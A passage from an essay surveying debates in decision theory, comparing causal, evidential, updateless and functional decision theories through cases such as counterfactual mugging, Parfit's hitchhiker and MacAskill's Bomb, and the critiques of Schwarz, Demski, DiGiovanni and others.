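The policy view also has less attractive consequences than paying a rescuer. In an example from abramdemski and JoshuaFox, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, and he steals a small amount. Under CDT she lets it go, because revenge would now only make her worse off. Under updateless decision theory she carries out the threat, provided people rarely steal from someone with her policy.

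The claim about utility has a simple proof if expected utility is measured by the prior. An updating agent's choices across all situations form a policy, and an agent that chooses policies has that policy among its options. It will choose a different one only if that has higher expected utility by the prior, so by that measure it never does worse than the updating agent. In the urn problem it does equally well, and in the mugging it does $4,950 better in expectation.

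This proof assumes that other parties respond to the agent's policy and not to how the agent arrived at it. Demski and colleagues use the same assumption to prove that UDT 1.1 is reflectively stable. For any policy that involves rewriting oneself, another produces the same outward behaviour without a rewrite. If only behaviour affects the payoff, the two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers the rewrite. Demski and colleagues call the result "not very satisfying", because the agent picks its entire policy in one calculation and never has to trust a later self whose choices it cannot foresee. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* doubted the assumption. A person's decision about how to program an AI might correlate mostly with other people's decisions, while the AI's own decision a thousand years later might correlate with those of other AIs. Handing the decision to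 the AI could then change what depends on it, even if the act stayed the same.

The other strong argument for paying doesn't rely on a prior. In a symmetric version of the mugging, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that pays on both sides ends up with $9,900 whether it sees heads or tails, and an agent that refuses on both sides ends up with nothing. Paying on both sides is therefore better whatever the odds of the coin. But an updating agent treats what it would have done on the other side as fixed, so it refuses on both sides to save $100.

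The payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma between the agent and a counterpart who sees the coin land the other way. If only one of them would pay, that one loses $100 and the other gains $10,000. Some readers thought an EDT agent might also pay, taking its choice as evidence of what it would have done had the coin landed the other way. Others answered that the two see different coin results, so their choices need not match.

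The symmetric case is a serious problem for anyone who thinks an agent should never consider what it would have done after a different observation, but it is weaker support for paying in Nesov's original case. Someone could pay Omega in the symmetric version, where payers always come out ahead, and refuse in the original, where the agent that pays gets nothing back. The commenters who discussed the symmetric version thought that position an unprincipled compromise, though it is based on a difference that most people would care about.

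### Whose prior?

In the original mugging, the case for paying depends on the prior, including the probability it assigns to meeting No-mega, the reverse predictor that rewards agents who would refuse Omega. An updating agent that has met Omega can ignore No-mega, but an updateless agent still gives No-mega its prior weight.

Demski, who is broadly sympathetic to updateless theories, develops this worry in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50% chance of ending up in a world run by lizards, who reward agents for having an updating agent's policy. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent refuses Omega even after learning that it is on Earth, because the policy the lizards reward includes what the agent does on Earth. A prior broad enough to learn from will contain many such worlds.

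One reader objected that every Bayesian agent can be misled by its prior. For example, an updating agent might give up apples for life because it expects a god to reward abstainers after death. Demski replied that updateless agents have this problem too, along with one of their own that is harder to fix. That seems right, because evidence that an updateless agent is not among the lizards does not reduce the lizards' influence on its policy.

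An updateless agent still uses evidence when the best policy depends on it. Demski and colleagues describe a mugging with a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses, then asks for $10 on one side and offers $100 on the other. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the best policy is to estimate the bias from them and pay when the chance of being asked is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, the best policy is to pay whatever the tosses show.

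In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski gives an example in which disregarding the evidence looks disastrous. Designers build an AI to serve human values, but they don't know whether humans value rainbows or puppies and consider each equally likely. The AI can find out which is right within three seconds. Making rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and making puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Finding out and then making what humans value has an expected value of 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows, so an updateless AI learns what humans want.

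Demski then supposes that the correct value, whichever it is, applies equally to what the AI does and to what it would have done in the other case. Always making rainbows is now worth ½ × 200 = 100, and finding out is still worth 95, so the updateless AI makes rainbows even when it is certain that humans want puppies.

Demski proposes treating the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. Each gets at least what it would expect from an updating agent, and the AI chooses the policy that maximises the product of their gains above that level. This is equivalent to replacing the agent's honest prior with a "fair prior". A commenter objected that if both candidates care equally about both cases, rainbows are the right choice because they take fewer resources to make. Demski answered that the even odds express uncertainty about what humans truly value, and that a policy can be better by those true values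 even if it scores lower by the odds. The proposal doesn't help when two hypotheses are exactly opposed, because they have nothing to gain from a bargain. It also gives up the claim that an agent should simply maximise expected utility under the prior it has.

Cole Wyeth reports in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) that updateless theorists he spoke to had also not settled when the prior should date from. On the strongest view, it predates the agent's creation, in case someone examined the agent's code before deciding whether to build it. The agent would then choose policies from almost total ignorance. If the prior also covers mathematics, Wyeth adds, an agent could follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about a piece of mathematics. Demski and colleagues share the concern, calling the prior of an agent with limited computing power "terrible"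 because its earliest beliefs can be almost anything. CDT and EDT agents can decide from their current beliefs alone, but an updateless agent also needs a prior, which Demski calls "a real cost of UDT" in *Coherent Care*.

One response is to be only partly updateless. Martín Soto's *The lattice of partial updatelessness* (2024) explores agents that differ in which information they update on. A commenter on Demski's 2024 essay stressed that such a compromise does not remove the trade-off, because in any single decision an agent either uses a piece of information or keeps the strategic advantage of not using it. Demski replied that an agent facing many such decisions can do some of each. For instance, if Omega returns every week to ask for $100 because of the same coin toss, the agent might pay for a while and then stop, whereas a strict updateless agent would keep paying forever.

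### Supposing that a fixed function had a different output

The second idea has its own difficulty, because what a function returns for a given input is a mathematical fact. If an agent's decision function returns "one box", supposing that it returned "both boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Schwarz and the philosopher William MacAskill object that FDT relies on such suppositions without an adequate account of them. It is unclear what else would be different if a mathematical truth were false. MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes are running the same algorithm, in which case it is also unclear which forecasts should vary with the agent's output.

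Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of such an account FDT's main drawback relative to CDT, but they regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although that assumption may well be contradictory. This comparison helps most while the agent is still unsure what its function returns, and less once the agent is nearly certain it will take one box but must still work out what would happen if it took two.

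They also considered having the agent suppose that it used a different function. But the predictor modelled the function the agent actually uses, so the agent would also have to suppose that the predictor's model had changed, which brings back the original difficulty.

Dai noticed in 2009 that the gap affects what agents do. In his example, two agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in turn, and the second has enough computing power to simulate the first completely. Once the second agent has worked out the first agent's move, that move no longer seems to depend on its own choice, so it defects. The first agent expects this and defects too. The second agent might have done better without running the simulation, but Dai's theory leaves that decision to the mathematical intuition, which the agent does not optimise.

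MacDermott and colleagues call this an epistemic problem. Nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent could learn by observation and experiment what depends logically on its decision. They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, because it needs only statistics about how agents with different policies fare.

Demski replies that choosing a policy in a single-player game does not require impossible suppositions. The rules give the payoff of every policy, and the player picks the best one, as in any other planning problem. If Omega's behaviour is part of the rules, the agent can calculate that paying is worth $4,950 without asking what would happen if a mathematical fact were different. The hitchhiker can reason the same way if the driver's behaviour is part of the rules. But this reply does not cover a dilemma between two agents who each reason about the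 other, or retro-blackmail, where choosing policies without logical dependence still leads the agent to pay.

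## The case against stability as a test of rational choice

Like Parfit, most critics of the argument reject only premise (4), which says that a theory whose followers would pay to replace it is not the right theory of rational choice. Later philosophers have added reasons for rejecting this premise.

### Right acts and useful dispositions

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) distinguishes a criterion of right action from a procedure worth following. Checkmate is the criterion for winning at chess, but a player does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early, than by thinking only of checkmate. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, yet they may do more good by keeping promises without working out the consequences. Learning that utilitarianism is true might even make someone a worse person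 by utilitarian standards, but that would not make it false. MacAskill regards CDT as a criterion for acts. If he is right, its followers' wish to use a different procedure does not refute it.

MacAskill proposes a "global" version of CDT, which assesses acts, dispositions, rules and characters alike by what they would cause. For the hitchhiker in the desert, the right disposition is to pay, because the driver rescues people with that disposition. Once he is in the city, the right act is to refuse. These verdicts are consistent because one assesses a disposition and the other an act, so a man who pays does the wrong thing out of the right disposition.

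Demski replied under MacAskill's post that distinguishing these levels does not show that the best options at each level may conflict. He thinks the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should consist of the best acts. He noted that global CDT can also assess the output an algorithm gives for a particular input. If the driver makes her forecast by running the man's own algorithm, making that algorithm output "pay" for the city would change her forecast too. "Pay" is then the best output and refusing is the best act, even though the output and the act are the same event in the city.

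A defender can answer that the man never has to choose both, because in the desert he can still shape his disposition and in the city he can choose only the act. This answer is coherent, but it covers only dispositions that the agent had reason to form in time. Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, objects that global CDT fails in a mugging the agent did not foresee, where Omega's coin was always bound to land as it did. Once the agent knows the result, it gives the other result no weight, even when assessing dispositions. If it was not already disposed to pay, global CDT gives it no reason to become so.

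### Which agents do better

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT on the grounds that its agents end up with more utility. Schwarz (2018) replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that this depends on how one measures success. In one example, a blackmailer can ruin someone but will keep quiet for $1. An FDT agent refuses to pay, because a blackmailer who can predict the refusal will usually not threaten it. But among agents who do face the threat, CDT agents do better, since they lose only $1 while FDT agents are ruined.

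One commenter pointed out that FDT agents would pay a sufficiently unreliable blackmailer. Suppose paying costs $1, ruin costs $100,000, and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay. Refusing is then the better policy only if he threatens fewer than one refuser in 100,000. Schwarz accepted that whether FDT agents pay depends on the blackmailer's error rate, but his objection requires only a blackmailer reliable enough that they would refuse.

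Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent would look at its whole life and count the threats it never receives, but the best design depends on the world the agent will live in. If someone gives FDT agents only bad options and CDT agents good ones, the engineer should not build an FDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such problems as unfair, because they want the outcome to depend only on what the agent does or would do. Schwarz replies that a causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair too, since the payoff depends on the contents of a box that the agent cannot affect. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar complaint in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), arguing that each theory does best by its own measure of expected utility, so doing best by one measure cannot show which theory is right.

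Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT agents seem to have worse lives. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather have a miserable life than none. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended childlessness, he would probably never have been born, so as an FDT agent he has children and is miserable. A CDT agent in his position stays childless and is happier. A commenter objected that the two agents face different problems, because only the FDT agent's existence depends on what FDT recommends. That is a fair description from a standpoint before the man's birth, but Schwarz is judging from within the man's life, after his father has made his choice.

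According to Schwarz, a CDT agent can get many of the same advantages by caring about different things. He imagines a prisoner and her clone. Each serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose the prisoner cares as much about her clone's years in prison as about her own. If the clone stays silent, they serve two years in total if she does too and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, they serve ten either way, so under CDT she has reason to stay silent. Likewise, a CDT agent too proud to give in to blackmail will deter blackmailers who know this. Such an agent still takes both of Newcomb's boxes, but Schwarz thinks that situation practically never arises.

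A selfish CDT agent that would pay to become proud wants to replace its desires but keep its decision theory. One reader objected that this case blurs the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategies. The case does involve a change of goals, but it also exposes a gap in premise (4). If an agent's wanting to replace part of itself shows that the part is irrational, then selfish desires fail the test too. Yet decision theorists don't generally object to what an agent values, as Carlsmith (2021) remarks in *Can you control the past?*

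### Accepting a certain loss

MacAskill's best-known objection relies on his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which a decision-maker who is certain which state the world is in and what each act will yield should choose the act that yields the most. CDT and EDT agents obey this principle, but FDT agents sometimes break it, most dramatically in a case he calls Bomb.

An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death if it takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if she expected the agent to take the right box. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Her note says she predicted that the agent would take the right box. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor. Under CDT and EDT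 the agent pays the $100, while under FDT it takes the box with the bomb.

In advance, the sums favour Left. Let D be the dollar value the agent places on avoiding this death. An agent with the policy of taking the left box meets the bomb only if the predictor errs, so the policy has an expected cost of D/10²⁴. An agent with the policy of taking the right box pays $100 almost every time. Left is the better policy when

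D/10²⁴ < 100, that is, when D < 10²⁶.

That limit is roughly a trillion times the world's yearly economic output. Anyone who drives across town to save $100 accepts a far greater risk of death.

Yet this does not settle what the agent should do once it sees the bomb. Demski compares the agent's complaint to that of a gambler who took excellent odds, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. But the agent can still save its life for $100, so it is more like a gambler who has lost but not yet paid, and can still refuse to.

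One reply to MacAskill describes a bet on a fair coin in which a predictor stakes $2 against an agent's $1. Nobody enforces the bet, and the predictor pays a winning agent only if it expects the agent would have paid after losing. An agent that would pay gains 50 cents on average, but one that obeys Guaranteed Payoffs would keep its dollar after losing, so the predictor pays it nothing when it wins. The principle therefore prevents an agent from accepting a small loss under one outcome for a larger gain under another, unless something forces it to pay.

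Carlsmith points out that paying Parfit's driver also breaks the principle. He finds the principle attractive in the abstract but would happily pay the driver, so he does not regard breaking it as decisive against a theory. This is a good reply to people who share his judgement about the driver. It has little force against MacAskill, whose global CDT already classes paying as the wrong act.

Wei Dai thought that one version of Bomb does work against updateless decision theory, at least for human beings. MacAskill's description doesn't say what the simulated agent sees. If it sees an empty left box, the predictor has forecast only what the agent does when it sees no bomb, so an updateless agent that sees a bomb can take the right box. If the simulated agent sees a bomb, an agent that sees one cannot tell whether it is real or simulated. Someone who cares only about himself, whichever of the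 two he is, will take the right box, because he reasons that a simulation ends whatever he picks, while the left box kills him if he is real.

Updateless decision theory cannot accommodate this kind of selfishness. It assigns utilities to whole histories of the world and does not mark which person in them is "me", so its followers have to care about their copies. Dai thinks humans plausibly have such selfish values, though he sees no sense in building them into an AI. Another commenter answered that even this man, before he opened his eyes, would have wanted to commit to the left box. Dai agreed, but did not know what to say to a man who had made no such commitment and saw no reason to act as if he had.

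### Earlier and later selves

In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Brian Hedden (2012) argues that what a person rationally ought to do depends only on their present beliefs and desires, and that their options are the decisions they can make now. A sequence of acts spread over many years is not an option, so it cannot be irrational as a whole. In one of his examples, a nobleman donates money in his youth and again at 60, though at both ages he would have preferred a different combination of donations. If he believed when young that he could settle both donations, he was irrational not to do so. If he could not bind his older self, each decision may have been rational when he made it. Hedden compares the stages of a life, which he calls time-slices, to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who can each choose rationally and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

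In a Substack essay, Anthony DiGiovanni uses this view to argue against updateless theories. In his view, the later self owes the earlier one only what it was already bound to do. An earlier intention does not bind it, just as one person's support for a social norm does not oblige everyone else to follow it. If the earlier self can bind the later one, it should, as ordinary theories already recommend. If it cannot, the later self has to act on what it knows. The policy of paying is best only when judged by the prior, and DiGiovanni thinks that citing the prior at this point begs the question.

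DiGiovanni argues that planning still has a point on this view, even though some time always passes between forming an intention and acting on it, because in most cases either nothing relevant changes in between or the intention itself determines what the person does. People who have talked themselves into going to the gym also find it easier to carry on than to go home, whereas nothing similar makes it attractive to leave $1,000 in an open box.

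Carlsmith argues for paying in the hitchhiker's case. Stranded in the desert, Carlsmith would willingly set up a bomb to blow off an arm in the city if the driver went unpaid. If such a drastic device is worth having, Carlsmith sees no reason not to just pay. There may be no bombs in the desert, but the ability to make and keep a commitment is always available. DiGiovanni compares this to a case in which your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, finds you safe in the city, and a frail and harmless driver demands that she burn $5. On the time-slice view, your later self has no more reason to comply than she has.

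The comparison will persuade only someone who already thinks of a later self as a different person. But Carlsmith's question doesn't refute the time-slice view either, because the ability to keep commitments is a way of binding oneself. DiGiovanni agrees that people who have this ability should use it, but worries that many overestimate how much of it they have. A hitchhiker who only believes he has committed himself will not fool a driver who predicts well. Carlsmith and DiGiovanni still disagree about an agent who reaches the city without having bound himself, and Carlsmith suspects that the only question left about such an agent is whether to call paying "rational".

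### What counts as the decision problem

That suspicion may understate the disagreement, because the two sides also differ about what a decision problem is. Schwarz told a commenter that how an agent came to face a choice usually doesn't affect what it should choose. Demski holds that anyone stating a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes illustrates the difference, as long as the problem specifies which observation the predictor simulates.

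In the version that MacDermott and colleagues use, she fills the second box if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing it full. The page *Parfit's Hitchhiker* notes the similarity to the rescue in the desert. Suppose that she instead simulates the agent seeing the second box empty, and fills it only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 even then. The best policy is now to leave the $1,000 if the second box is empty and to take both if it is full. If she is right 99% of the time, this policy is worth

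0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,990,

compared with $11,000 for always taking both. But an agent that follows it and sees an empty box has already missed the million, and now gives up the $1,000 as well. This is Bomb with milder stakes.

Schwarz holds that the agent looking at the empty box is choosing between $1,000 and nothing, and that the predictor has already acted. Demski includes in the problem the forecast and the full box that the agent might have seen, so on this view the agent is carrying out one part of a policy worth $990,990.

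A popular compromise is that CDT and FDT are both right because they answer different questions. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran defends this view in a comment on Schmied's essay. He argues that CDT identifies the rational act and FDT the rational algorithm, and that in Newcomb's problem the rational algorithm does not output the rational act. He compares this to the conflict between act and rule utilitarianism.

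In *Coherent Care*, Demski argues against the compromise. He says that if a decision problem is just a set of beliefs and a list of available acts, we cannot tell whether a follower of a given theory could ever face it. In the smoking lesion problem, for example, smoking is supposed to be evidence of a lesion. But if everyone followed CDT, everyone would smoke, so smoking would not be evidence of a lesion. Demski therefore defines a decision problem as a process that consults an agent's decision procedure in one or more situations and then produces an outcome. He compares theories by their average results, and updateless decision theory does best. He adds that an agent's decisions belong together because they serve a shared purpose, much as an animal's organs do, so good advice should not make them work against one another.

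The first point is a useful check on examples, but Bomb passes it, since an FDT agent will meet the bomb once in 10²⁴ cases. Averaging results from before the observation also means adopting the standpoint that the critics reject. Demski leaves the critics two possible replies. He considers a stricter rule, under which the agent's beliefs must be accurate whenever the process consults it, even inside a predictor's imagination. An agent that sees a full box must then allow that the agent itself may be imaginary. It might therefore leave the $1,000 while still updating, as in the simulation defence of CDT. He also allows that an agent might refuse Omega because it cares about the real world and not about one that never came to be.

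Schmied proposes a different way to reconcile the two sides, called "commitment theory". On this theory, people should make one "great commitment" to act from now on in the ways it would have been good to bind themselves to act earlier. They would then do what FDT agents do, without having to call every such act rational. Schmied restates Bomb so that the predictor forecasts what the agent does on seeing the bomb, and imagines a committed agent who takes the bomb out of loyalty to its past self. Schmied thinks the updateless side is closer to the truth, but intends the proposal for people who find FDT's verdicts absurd.

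A CDT agent that made this commitment for its causal benefits would become Son of CDT, because the commitment can improve only the forecasts it can still influence. Schmied replies that nobody has been predicting people closely enough for the difference to matter. DiGiovanni's doubt about intentions is harder to answer. Schmied's evidence that people can bind themselves this way is that they tell themselves to get up early and then do so, but getting up early is very different from choosing to burn.

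Bentham's Bulldog rejects such a compromise within decision theory, holding that the theory is only about what it is rational to do at the time of choice. What disposition to have, or how to program an AI, is a separate question. In the essay's example, everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor with 99.9% accuracy wakes only those it expects to cut off a leg, painfully and for no benefit, thirty years after waking. An FDT agent that wakes up will eventually cut off its leg. Bentham's Bulldog finds this crazy, because anyone deciding whether to do it is already awake.

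The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with a leg in place of $1,000 and thirty years in place of the drive to the city. Many people who would pay the driver will want to keep the leg. The size of the loss may partly explain this, but the sleeper also owes nobody anything. Carlsmith warns that gratitude and the habit of keeping promises may influence our judgement of the hitchhiker. He suggests replacing the driver with a mean, unconscious AI that demands that the traveller burn the money in the street, then destroys itself before the traveller reaches the cash machine. Someone who would pay the driver but would not burn the money for the AI is probably moved by gratitude or a sense of obligation, and their willingness to pay the driver does not support premise (4).
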